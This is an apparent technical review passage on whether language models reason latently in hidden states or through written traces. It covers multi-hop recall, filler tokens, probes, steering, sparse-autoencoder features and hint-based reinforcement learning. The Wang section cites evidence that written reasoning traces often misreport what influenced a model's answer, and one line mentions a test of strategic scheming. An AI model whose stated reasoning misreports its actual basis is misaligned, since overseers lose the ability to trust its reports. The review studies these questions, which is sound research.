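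| Clue to the city | Hidden links before the city | Astra | Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 0 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The last national capital downstream on the Danube | 1 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 2 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 3 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The difference between 70% and 62% could easily be chance, but the drop from 62% to 20% is too large for that. Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the extra step is a more likely cause of the drop than missing knowledge. The attempts all use one chain of facts, so accuracy on other chains could fall more suddenly or more gradually.

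Subramani estimates that Astra's limit is around four or five hops when at least one fact is fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol. In the horizon follow-up, Astra followed ten hops without an error when the prompt gave the links. For Astra, as for Opus 4.5, reading the links is much easier than recalling them.

Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, a design that Raschka explains in an article on the model. A looped transformer runs the text through some of its layers more than once before producing a token. Subramani suggests that this gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from the lower layers, so it could still use a fact stored below the layer where it finished the previous step. The hypothesis fits the results, but Astra differs from Sol in other ways, and OpenAI attributes the improvement to greater intelligence rather than looping. Testing the hypothesis would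 require two similar models, one with loops and one without.

### Extra tokens with no content

Filler can help a model even though it contains no information about the problem. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reported that commercial models of the time, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, gained nothing from it on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. By late 2025, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on Greenblatt's competition problems from 45% to 51%. Dots, meaningless Latin text, and repeating the problem five times worked about as well.

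The prompt had explained that the numbers would give the model extra space to process the problem. Accuracy was still 50% when Greenblatt removed this explanation, and 51% when the prompt called the numbers "distractor tokens". The extra tokens themselves therefore seem to help, not just any encouragement from the explanation.

Filler tokens can't help in the same way as a reasoning trace, because they are fixed in advance and can't record intermediate results. They give the model more positions to work at in parallel, with the same number of layers at each. *Reading Between the Dots* (ICML 2026) found that two open models use these positions, since swapping the activations stored there between two questions also swapped the answers.

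The gain from filler counts as latent capability because filler contains no part of the solution. But filler doesn't always help. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score on the competition problems by 12 percentage points, but counting to 10 lowered its score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by 14 points. On generated arithmetic, filler reduced Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53% to 32%.

### What makes a direct solution possible

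Four factors could determine whether a model needs written reasoning: whether it has stored the answer, how many steps depend on earlier ones, how many intermediate results it must hold at once, and whether it has to search among alternatives. Most of the experiments change several of these factors together.

| Comparison | Main difference | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops or three, from memory | Dependent steps | Number of stored facts to recall |
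| Two hops or three, from tables in the prompt | Dependent steps | Length of the prompt |
| Adding two facts or six | Results to hold | Facts to recall and size of the total |
| A sum, or the element with that number | One dependent step | One more stored fact to recall |
| Short tasks or long ones | Human time | All four features, and the amount to read |

Dependent steps are the best-supported limit on what models can solve without written reasoning, particularly when a later step needs a stored fact. The number of results a model must hold seems to matter less. Greenblatt found that models were better at adding several facts than at following a chain of the same number of hops, though the difference was smaller than expected.

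No experiment here isolates the effect of search. Astra's low scores on sudoku and KenKen suggest that search matters, but these puzzles also require keeping track of many cells and making deductions in order. Astra solved 78% of chess puzzles, which also involve search, perhaps because it recognised familiar patterns. Researchers could compare sudoku grids that a fixed chain of deductions can solve with grids that require trying a number and backing up. The two sets would need the same number of empty cells and the same number of deductions, because otherwise the harder grids would also have more steps.

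A direct solution can therefore involve several steps, and models differ in which problems they can solve directly. Astra solved the Belgrade question directly in all 20 attempts, but Sol did so in only 30% of attempts. If reasoning lengths do form two groups, some problems should move from the long group to the short one as models improve.

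## Evidence from models' internal states

Tests of a model's answers, with or without hints, show little about what happens between the question and the answer. At every token, each layer of a language model produces a hidden state, a list of numbers, often thousands long, that it passes to the next layer. Researchers can record these numbers and change them while the model runs.

### Probes and steering

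A probe is a small classifier or formula that researchers train to use a model's hidden state to predict something, such as whether the model's answer will be right. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. If a linear probe predicts well on new questions, the hidden state contains the information in an easily readable form.

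The model may still not use that information. In an example from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. When it chose wrongly, a probe on its last layer found the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. A probe can also succeed by detecting something else. If geometry questions happen to get long traces, a probe can predict length by recognising geometry.

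Steering tests whether a hidden state affects the model's output. Researchers add a chosen direction, which is another list of numbers, to the hidden state and see whether the output changes. Almost any direction will change the output if enough of it is added, so a steering experiment also needs a comparison with other directions.

### Predicting length before the trace begins

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a reasoning model would write from its hidden state at the marker that opens the trace. They tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems at five difficulty levels. The correlation between predicted and actual length was above 0.8 across a range of these models.

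The probe predicts a graded quantity, the number of tokens, but the actual lengths could still fall into two groups. If half the traces had about 1,000 tokens and half had about 10,000, a probe that only distinguished the two groups would also get a high correlation.

The steering experiment has the same ambiguity. Sheng and colleagues subtracted the average hidden state for the easiest problems from the average for each of the four harder levels. The four differences pointed in almost the same direction and were larger for harder problems. Subtracting a vector in this direction from the hidden states as the model ran made it more likely to end its reasoning trace, which shortened the reasoning and generally lowered accuracy. The answer after the trace stayed about the same length.

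These averages could reflect either a continuous representation of effort or just two distinct states. Suppose each problem puts the model in either an "easy" or a "hard" state, and the hard state becomes more common at each level. The average would then move along a straight line between the two states, even though no single problem was in between. Plotting individual problems along the direction would show whether they form two clusters.

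Two later papers also predict graded lengths. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) predicts them before the trace begins, for models that handle images as well as text. *How Much is Left?* (2026) predicts the number of tokens remaining at each point in a response, and compares its probe with a constant guess and a simple countdown. Such comparisons are needed because a probe can seem accurate just by learning the typical length.

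### Predicting success

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's success from its hidden states at the end of the prompt. Some probes predicted the share of attempts that succeed, and others predicted a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the most common of five answers was right. For the yes-or-no probes, they report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen solved problem gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Guessing gives 0.5. They also trained probes to predict how hard each problem was for students who sat the AMC, an American school competition.

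The table shows their results for gpt-oss-20b. The accuracy and AUROC columns cover three sets of mathematics problems, and the correlations are for AMC problems.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy | AUROC (right or wrong) | Correlation with success rate | Correlation with human difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.83 |

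A formula that used only the words in the question did worse on every measure, so the hidden states contain information beyond the question's vocabulary.

With more reasoning, success became harder to predict in advance, possibly because more of the outcome depends on what happens during the trace. Part of the drop in the correlations may come from measurement, because Lugoloobi and colleagues made only five attempts per problem with this model. If the true success rate on a problem is 95%, all five attempts succeed 77% of the time, so many problems would tie at a perfect score. The researchers also conclude that binary success is easier to predict than the success rate, but they compare an AUROC with a correlation, which are on different scales.

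The same model wrote longer reasoning traces on problems that people find hard, even when it could solve them easily. Reasoning length is therefore a poor indicator of which problems are hard for the model.

Other studies predict binary outcomes. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) uses a probe to predict, before generation, whether written reasoning will reach the right answer. The probe did better than a classifier that saw only the text. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a probe predicts whether a model will call an external tool before the reasoning trace begins. Steering that signal changed both the decision and the reasoning that led up to it.

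### When the first guess is wrong

A trace can also be long because the model's reasoning disagrees with its first impression. Dang, Li and colleagues tested this idea in *The First Impression Problem* (ICLR 2026). They measured the first impression by closing the reasoning trace immediately and making the model answer. They did this 64 times per question, with four different wordings. They then let the model reason normally and measured how far the 64 guesses were from its final answer, using the average distance for numbers and the share of guesses that differed for multiple-choice questions.

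They sorted the questions in each set by this gap and split them in half. The table shows the average length in tokens for each half. In the letter-counting task, the model counts how often a letter appears in a word. KnowLogic is a set of multiple-choice logic questions.

| Model | Letter counting | KnowLogic | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 557 → 736 (+32%) | 2,966 → 4,214 (+42%) | 7,935 → 9,764 (+23%) |
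| QwQ-32B | 716 → 866 (+21%) | 5,695 → 7,167 (+26%) | 10,240 → 13,522 (+32%) |
| R1-14B | 944 → 1,229 (+30%) | 5,714 → 6,928 (+21%) | 8,882 → 12,710 (+43%) |

The AIME results are weak. Each half has only about 15 problems, and lengths vary so much that DeepSeek-R1's difference could easily be due to chance. The guesses were also almost never right, so the gap depends heavily on how large the correct number is. The letter-counting results are much more reliable because that set has 10,000 words.

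One objection is that harder questions produce both worse guesses and longer traces, so Dang and colleagues looked at where in the trace the model first reached its final answer. Within a task, the model usually reached it at about the same point whether the gap was small or large, and the extra length came from rechecking afterwards. This is a reasonable check, though there were exceptions on KnowLogic.

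### Changing the guess

Two interventions on R1-14B test whether the first impression causes the extra length. In one, the researchers deleted the question from the prompt as soon as the model had reached its answer, then let it continue. The remaining text became 31% to 53% shorter, depending on the task, while accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on letter counting and rose on the harder sets. However, deleting the question removes the first impression and also leaves the model with less to check its answer against.

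The other intervention is better because it leaves the question in place. The researchers trained the model on 50 rewordings of a statement such as "There are 3 letters 'r' in the word 'strawberry'", then asked it to count the letters in that word. As a control, they trained it on similar statements about other words.

| Words | Statement in training | Average length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
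| First guess close to the model's answer | False, about another word | 356 | 89.5% |
| First guess close to the model's answer | False, about this word | 455 | 83.4% |
| First guess far from the model's answer | True, about another word | 601 | 67.0% |
| First guess far from the model's answer | True, about this word | 412 | 76.6% |

A false belief about the word lengthened the response by 28%, and a true one shortened it by 31%. With 500 words in each group, both differences are far too large to be due to chance. The training may have changed how quickly the model first reached an answer as well as how much it rechecked, but the result is still good evidence that what a model has learned about an answer can affect how long it reasons.

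The standard deviation of response length rose from 147 to 478 tokens after training on a false statement about the word. The average rose by only 99 tokens, so the conflict probably made some responses very long and left many others almost unchanged. A second group of long traces could therefore appear even if the questions stayed the same.

Dang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the model's most common guess from the hidden states of the question. It was right for 85% of 200 test words, and a similar probe was right over 72% of the time when the model was about to recheck its work. These results fit the idea that the guess persists, but because the guess depends on the word, a probe could learn to predict it from the word alone.

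These experiments suggest that a long trace is not a reliable sign of difficulty. Counting the letters in "strawberry" takes few steps, but a model whose initial internal guess is wrong may count several times. The length up to the first appearance of the final answer is probably a better measure of difficulty than the total length. Training a model to write less doesn't solve the problem. One method cut R1-14B's traces on letter counting roughly in half, but traces in the larger-gap half were still 27% longer than the others, compared with 32% before.

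### Starting the reasoning from inside

Steering can also make a model reason without being asked to. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find a direction for this in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a very large set (*Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, 2026). Each direction is called a feature and ideally corresponds to one recognisable thing.

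He and colleagues compared the features that were active when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning with those active when it asked for a direct answer. They tested the features that differed most and kept those that raised accuracy on training questions when boosted. They then asked for direct answers to new questions and boosted the chosen feature only at the first generated token. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

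| Model | Direct prompt | Direct prompt, steered | Reasoning prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9% (14) | 60.6% (357) | 59.7% (400) |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5% (32) | 60.0% (141) | 61.1% (421) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2% (5) | 70.9% (101) | 92.7% (181) |

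These gains are large, and they count as latent capability because the boost contains no information about the question. But the token counts show that the steered models usually wrote out some steps. The feature seems to start written reasoning, as an ordinary prompt can, so the experiment doesn't show that the models can solve these problems without writing out steps.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, steering made no clear difference. A token limit is a more likely explanation than the one He and colleagues give, which is that the questions need little multi-step reasoning. With a reasoning prompt, Qwen3-4B's responses averaged 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests that nearly all of them hit a limit of about 512. Its accuracy was 18.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The same limit may have lowered the Qwen scores in the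 last column of the table, which would make steering's scores look closer to those of a reasoning prompt than they should.

The controls are fairly good. Adding the average difference between the two kinds of prompt worked less well, raising Gemma-3-4B only to 16.2%. A prompt that asked for words like "First" and "Next" but no reasoning didn't activate the feature in Llama-3.1-8B. When the researchers suppressed 25 such features in Qwen3-4B during prompted reasoning, GSM8K accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1%, although the responses stayed long. Suppressing 25 unrelated features equally strongly would show how much of that drop is general damage to the model.

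### Are they reasoning features?

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, doubt that such features represent reasoning. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text. Inserting a few words associated with each feature into the web text was enough to activate 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination.

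Gemini 3 Pro tested 248 of the remaining features by writing ordinary text to activate each one and rewording reasoning text to stop activating it. None of the 248 passed the test. Boosting three features in Gemma-3-12B didn't improve its accuracy on AIME or GPQA and mostly lowered it.

The zero is hard to interpret because the test is very strict, and perhaps no single feature could pass it. Running the test on features with a well-established meaning would help show whether it is too strict. The result doesn't contradict the gains on GSM8K, since He and colleagues chose features by the effect of boosting them, while Ma and colleagues chose them by the text that activated them. A feature that responds to phrases like "Let's break down" could still start a worked solution when boosted, so "reasoning trigger" would be a safer name for it than "reasoning feature".

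### Strategies inside a base model

If short and long traces come from different methods, the hidden states might show which method a model is using. Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, looked for this in six kinds of artificial task, including sorting lists, finding paths through grids and solving linear equations. Each task had several valid procedures, and a program could determine which one a solution used. Linear probes could often identify the procedure from the base model's hidden states.

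At this point, the researchers had not yet trained the model to separate its strategies, but they had already trained it on solutions that used all of them, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary pretraining produces these strategies. The probes also worked best where the procedure was visible in the text, and there they may only have been detecting what the model had already written.

In the later training, which is more informative, Altabaa and Lafferty added a variable that the model could use to choose a strategy, without telling it which solutions used which procedure. With a suitable training objective, the same value of the variable tended to select the same procedure on related problems, while the model's overall mix of responses stayed about the same. Researchers could use such a variable to hold the strategy fixed and check whether one of the two groups of reasoning lengths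 disappears, which would directly test the two-group interpretation.

### Hidden states or written steps

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that reasoning happens mainly in hidden states and that the written trace shows only part of it. Wang compares this view with two others, that the written text is the reasoning and that the gains come from extra computation of any kind. Wang cites evidence that written traces often misreport what influenced an answer, that probes can predict correctness before the text reveals it, and that steering a few features can improve reasoning. Extra computation alone wouldn't explain why particular features matter. Wang presents the hidden-state view as a default assumption and acknowledges that many of the experiments didn't control for the amount of computation.

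However, written steps allow serial work that a single pass through the layers can't do, as the theorems on serial steps showed, and the text also serves as memory. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped a model after each step of its own reasoning and asked for the answer. Accuracy was 14% after two steps, 27% after three and 56% after the whole chain. If the model had chosen its answer at the start and then written a justification, accuracy should have been high from the first step. Forcing early answers may also have lowered accuracy somewhat, but that wouldn't easily explain the steady rise.

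Dang and colleagues saw something similar with letter counting. They took 100 words for which R1-14B's usual guess was 2 and the right answer was 3, and asked the model for an answer after each sentence of reasoning. On average, one sentence that spelled out the word was enough to remove the visible influence of the wrong guess.

The reply seems stronger to me than the claim that the trace is only a partial view, at least for problems with many dependent steps. Probes that predict success early don't show that the model already has the answer. A teacher can often predict, before a pupil starts a long division, that the pupil will get it right. The steering results don't show it either, because the steered models still wrote out steps. A direct test would be to boost the same feature and make the model answer immediately. If accuracy stayed near 73% for Llama-3.1-8B, the model would be doing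 most of the computation in its hidden states, and if it fell back to about 25%, the model would need the written steps.

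## Whether training with hints produces unaided ability

The hint experiments so far measure what a model can do with help. Some researchers also train a model with hints, then check whether it can solve problems without them that it used to fail. If it can, the ability may have been latent, or the model may have learned it from the hints.

### Why eight failures teach nothing

Most of this work uses a training algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model attempts a problem several times, a program gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0, and the algorithm turns the rewards into scores:

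$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s}.$$

$R_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$, and $\bar{R}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the problem doesn't change the model.

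A group of eight therefore gives a signal only if it contains both successes and failures, which happens with probability

$$1-(1-p)^8-p^8,$$

where $p$ is the success rate. That is 7.7% when $p$ is 1% and 94% when $p$ is 30%. A hint that raises the success rate from 1% to 30% makes the problem useful about twelve times as often. A hint that makes every attempt succeed removes the signal again.

However, training now rewards the model for solving the problem with the hint in the prompt, which may not help it solve the problem without the hint. *Off-Context GRPO* (Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gives a toy example in which a model can use either a shortcut that always works with the hint and never without it, or a sound method that works equally often in both cases. Training with the hint favours the shortcut, so accuracy rises to 100% with the hint and falls to zero without it.

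### Hints that the model writes itself

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method called SAGE. The model reads a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 and writes hints at three levels of detail, without stating the answer. It gets a hint only when every attempt in a group has failed, starting with the weakest hint.

One problem asks for the sum of all bases $b > 9$ in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. The weakest hint is to rewrite both numbers as expressions in $b$. The strongest gives the expressions, $b+7$ and $9b+7$, and suggests subtracting a multiple of the first from the second to eliminate $b$. The model still has to work out that $b+7$ must divide 56, which leaves $b = 21$ and $b = 49$, whose sum is 70.

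The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six sets of new mathematics problems. There were no hints in the tests.

| Model | Before training | Trained without hints | Trained with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 21.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.8 | 41.1 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 65.8 | 68.7 | 70.0 |

Hints added between 1.2 and 2.0 points, less than ordinary training had already added. On Qwen2.5-7B, SAGE took 2.3 times as long as training without hints, so some of the gain may come from extra computation. A faster version, which took 1.2 times as long, beat training without hints by 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points. These differences are small enough that chance variation between training runs could explain some of them.

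Hints helped more when Liao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on only the roughly 4,500 problems that had no successful attempts in earlier training. Training without hints raised accuracy on the new problems from 53.3% to 54.1%, while training with hints raised it to as much as 59.2%. But these tests limited responses to 2,048 tokens, and the untrained model scored 65.8% with a limit of about 8,000. Many of its failures at the shorter limit were probably unfinished answers, so training could have raised the score just by making responses shorter.

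### Less credit for hinted success

Agrawal and colleagues try to stop the model from relying on the hint by changing how much each hinted attempt counts. They multiply its score by

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x, h)},$$

the probability that the model would write response $y$ to problem $x$ without the hint $h$, divided by the probability that it would write it with the hint. If the success rate is $p$ without the hint and $q$ with it, the average weight is $p/q$ for successes and $(1-p)/(1-q)$ for failures. When a hint raises success from 1% to 50%, successes get an average weight of 0.02 and failures 1.98.

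In this exact form, the method can't reinforce a solution that the model would never write without the hint, because that solution's weight would be zero. A gain would therefore be good evidence that the solution was already present but rare. In practice, the researchers apply the correction to each token separately. A token that introduces the hinted idea gets little credit. Once the idea is in the response, though, the tokens that follow may be almost as probable without the hint and get nearly full credit. The method can therefore still reinforce much of a solution that depended on the hint.

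Qwen2.5-7B trained on 595 problems that it had failed in all 64 attempts. The hints were the first fifth, two fifths, and so on of a written solution, and each problem got the shortest hint that led to a success.

### Hinted problems and new ones

In *POPE* (2026), Qu, Setlur and colleagues also use the opening of a written solution as a hint. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts, giving it a hint half the time. The table compares both methods with ordinary GRPO. Each cell gives pass@1 then pass@16, in percent, always without hints. HMMT is a competition usually harder than AIME.

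| Method | Test problems | Before training | Trained without hints | Trained with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Context GRPO | Its training problems | 0.7 / 4.7 | 1.0 / 7.0 | 6.2 / 14.8 |
| Off-Context GRPO | Three sets of new problems | 26.8 / 49.0 | 27.8 / 49.6 | 31.7 / 51.4 |
| POPE | Its training problems | 0.6 / 7.4 | 13.6 / 32.9 | 15.5 / 42.5 |
| POPE | AIME 2025 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 53.1 / 82.6 |
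| POPE | HMMT 2025 | 29.1 / 53.0 | 31.0 / 63.8 | 37.8 / 67.5 |

Both methods improved unaided performance on the training problems, so some of what the model learned with hints carried over. These gains are weak evidence of a general ability, because the model had practised on the same problems and could have memorised some answers. A method can also do better on training problems without doing better on new ones. When Agrawal and colleagues trained a smaller 3-billion-parameter model with their own version of POPE, it solved its training problems in 6.1% of attempts, compared with 1.3% for Off-Context GRPO. On new problems it did slightly worse, with 24.0% against 25.2%, although each figure comes from a single training run.

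The gains on new problems are evidence of transfer, but they may have little to do with the content of the hints. In the Off-Context GRPO experiment, the model trained without hints had almost no successes to learn from, so the experiment is close to comparing training with no training. POPE includes a better comparison. When Qu and colleagues added 1,000 easier problems, the models trained with and without hints scored almost the same on AIME (62.0% and 61.9%). On HMMT, hints still raised pass@1 from 37.0% to 40.5% and pass@16 from 60.1% to 70.4%.

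Adding the easier problems also made training without hints much less effective on the hard ones. Pass@1 on the hard problems was 2.2% without hints, compared with 14.0% with them. Qu and colleagues attribute this to "ray interference", a tendency for training to keep improving performance on problems that already earn rewards, which hinders progress on the rest.

They attribute the transfer to models going back over earlier steps. When a model restates or reconsiders part of a hint, it practises from points in the solution that it could plausibly reach alone. To test this, they told the model to continue from the hint without repeating or referring to it. After training, the model did better with hints and worse without them, as their explanation predicts. But the instruction could also have reduced transfer by making hinted responses less like ordinary ones.

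### Solutions that were already there

A model that fails 128 times may still be able to solve the problem occasionally. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved POPE's hard problems in 0.57% of new attempts. If that rate were the same for every problem, pass@16 would be 8.7%, close to the actual 7.4%, and pass@128 would be about 52%. The untrained model might then solve more of these problems in 128 attempts than the trained one did in 16. But the successes could instead come from a minority of the problems, with the model unable to solve the rest. Sampling several thousand attempts per problem before training would help determine which explanation is right.

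Rare successes also explain how training without hints raised pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6%. At that starting rate, with eight attempts per problem, the model would solve about eleven of the 256 problems at least once, which is enough for training to start.

The results for Off-Context GRPO support the same conclusion. On new problems, training with hints raised pass@1 by 3.9 points over ordinary GRPO but pass@16 by only 1.8. In two smaller models, pass@1 rose by nearly two points while pass@16 fell slightly. Training seems to have made correct solutions more frequent without greatly increasing the number of problems the model could solve.

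### The case that training only makes solutions more frequent

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made this argument about reinforcement learning in general. They gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, both before and after training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew.

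The clearest experiment follows Qwen2.5-7B through training on competition problems. The table shows its results on 821 similar problems it had not trained on.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The starting models also solved nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. On AIME 2024, a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 19 of the 30 problems, and the starting model solved those 19 and four more.

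Some correct answers could be lucky guesses. An AIME problem has 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To address this, Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that the model could sometimes guess without working them out, then read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The starting model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. Guessing therefore doesn't explain all the correct answers, but six problems are too few to estimate how much it contributes.

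They also argue that the trained model's solutions are already probable under the starting model. They measured the perplexity of responses to two problems, which is low when a model predicts the text well. But perplexity averages over all the tokens. In a response of 1,000 tokens, lowering one token's probability from 1 to one in a million raises perplexity by only about 1.4%. A solution could therefore have low perplexity even if the starting model would almost never produce its key step.

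A model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. This makes the pass@k findings more convincing, because it shows that the test can detect when training widens the range of problems a model can solve.

Newer results mostly support Yue and colleagues. Yang compared 20 reasoning models with the models they started from and measured how much of the improvement came from problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. After subtracting the reverse cases, these problems contributed at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four problem sets. Of the 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, only 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more attempts or read the solutions.

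Much of the apparent gain came from the trained models finishing within the token limit. On one group of problems where training seemed to help at a 4,000-token limit, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models scored 80%. All 20 started as reasoning models, so training may have had less to add than it would to an ordinary base model.

### How much the trained model supplies

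Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the individual token choices that make a trained model better. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's preferred next token whenever the two models' preferences differed. Replacing only about 4% of tokens this way raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 18.4%, nearly the trained model's 19.3%.

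The trained model made about 250 choices in each response, or about 4% of the average 6,217 tokens. Those choices could supply a lot of information, so the result doesn't establish that the base model could already do 96% of the work. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out a good solution when something else makes the key choices, and the hint experiments suggest the same.

Making the base model start its response with "Alright" is a simpler intervention and better evidence of latent capability. It raised pass@1 to 13.2%, an increase about a third as large as the gain from training. The word contains no information about the problem, so the additional correct answers must come from abilities the base model already had.

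Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training only makes the model's most probable responses more probable. They used power sampling, which favours responses that are already likely under the base model, without training. It gave no consistent improvement on AIME. So if the solutions were already latent in the base model, many of them were probably not among its most probable responses.

### The case for new abilities

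POPE is the strongest experiment on the other side, because its model failed all 128 attempts at every hard problem before training and solved 42.5% of them within 16 attempts afterward. Training without hints reached 32.9%, so most of this improvement is evidence about reinforcement learning in general. The gain is much too large to be luck on a retest, but the untrained model had rare successes, so it is unclear how many of the problems were beyond its ability.

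*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on a planned progression of problems (a curriculum) can enable a model to solve problems that its base model fails to solve even at large $k$. This contradicts the idea that reinforcement learning can never widen the range of solvable problems. It is compatible with the finding that standard training rarely widens this range, because standard training gets no signal from the problems just outside it.

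Even a real increase at large $k$ doesn't mean the model learned every part of the solution. In the earlier five-step example, the model could already do each step some of the time, and making each step more reliable raised the success rate of the whole chain from 0.24% to 17%.

Rewards for correct final answers don't always teach a model to combine steps like this. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) shows mathematically that training can fail even on very simple combinations when the base model is poor. For example, a model that is bad at the later steps might reach the correct answer 1% of the time after taking the right first step, but 5% of the time by making a crude guess. Training would then initially favour the guess. A hint that gets the model past the steps it is bad at could make training favour the right first step instead.

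### Telling the explanations apart

If a model succeeds after training with hints, it may have had the ability already, learned something from the hints, or learned to combine skills it already had. These explanations predict different results in tests before and after training.

| Test, always without hints | Already present | Taught by the hints | Combined from known skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of attempts before training | Some valid solutions | None | None or very few |
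| Each step as a separate question before training | The model can do every step | At least one step fails | The model can do every step |
| After training with equally useful hints about unrelated ideas | Similar improvement | Little improvement | Improvement if the steps combine in a similar way |

The researchers would need to make many attempts, because even 3,000 failures in a row only show that the success rate is probably below 0.1%. They would also need to read the successful solutions and allow enough tokens for nearly every attempt to finish.

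Testing the steps separately could show whether a hint supplied a missing step. For the equation with nested square roots discussed earlier, the experimenters could ask the model to subtract two given equations, factor the result and discard invalid roots. They would also need to test whether the model ever names the inner root without being told to, since the hint supplies that step. If the model never does this on any problem before training but does it regularly on new problems afterward, it has probably learned the idea from the hints. If it already used the idea on easier equations, training may only have taught it when to use the idea.

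The most informative control would train one model with hints that teach the idea needed for new test problems, and another with hints that teach unrelated ideas but raise success during training by the same amount. Both models would get the same number of training steps and attempts, so they would have similar amounts of signal to learn from. If both improved equally on the test problems, the content of the hints would matter little, and the gain would probably come from better use of existing abilities. If the model given the relevant hints improved more, that would suggest it had learned their content.

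Yang ran a small related experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model and physics problems that it almost never solved. The model lacked the setup, such as which physical principle applies. Yang supplied this in five ways during training, including as a hint and as a separate question, then tested the model on new problems without that help. None of the five methods clearly did better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The model improved on the new problems, but mainly because it finished more of its answers within the token limit.
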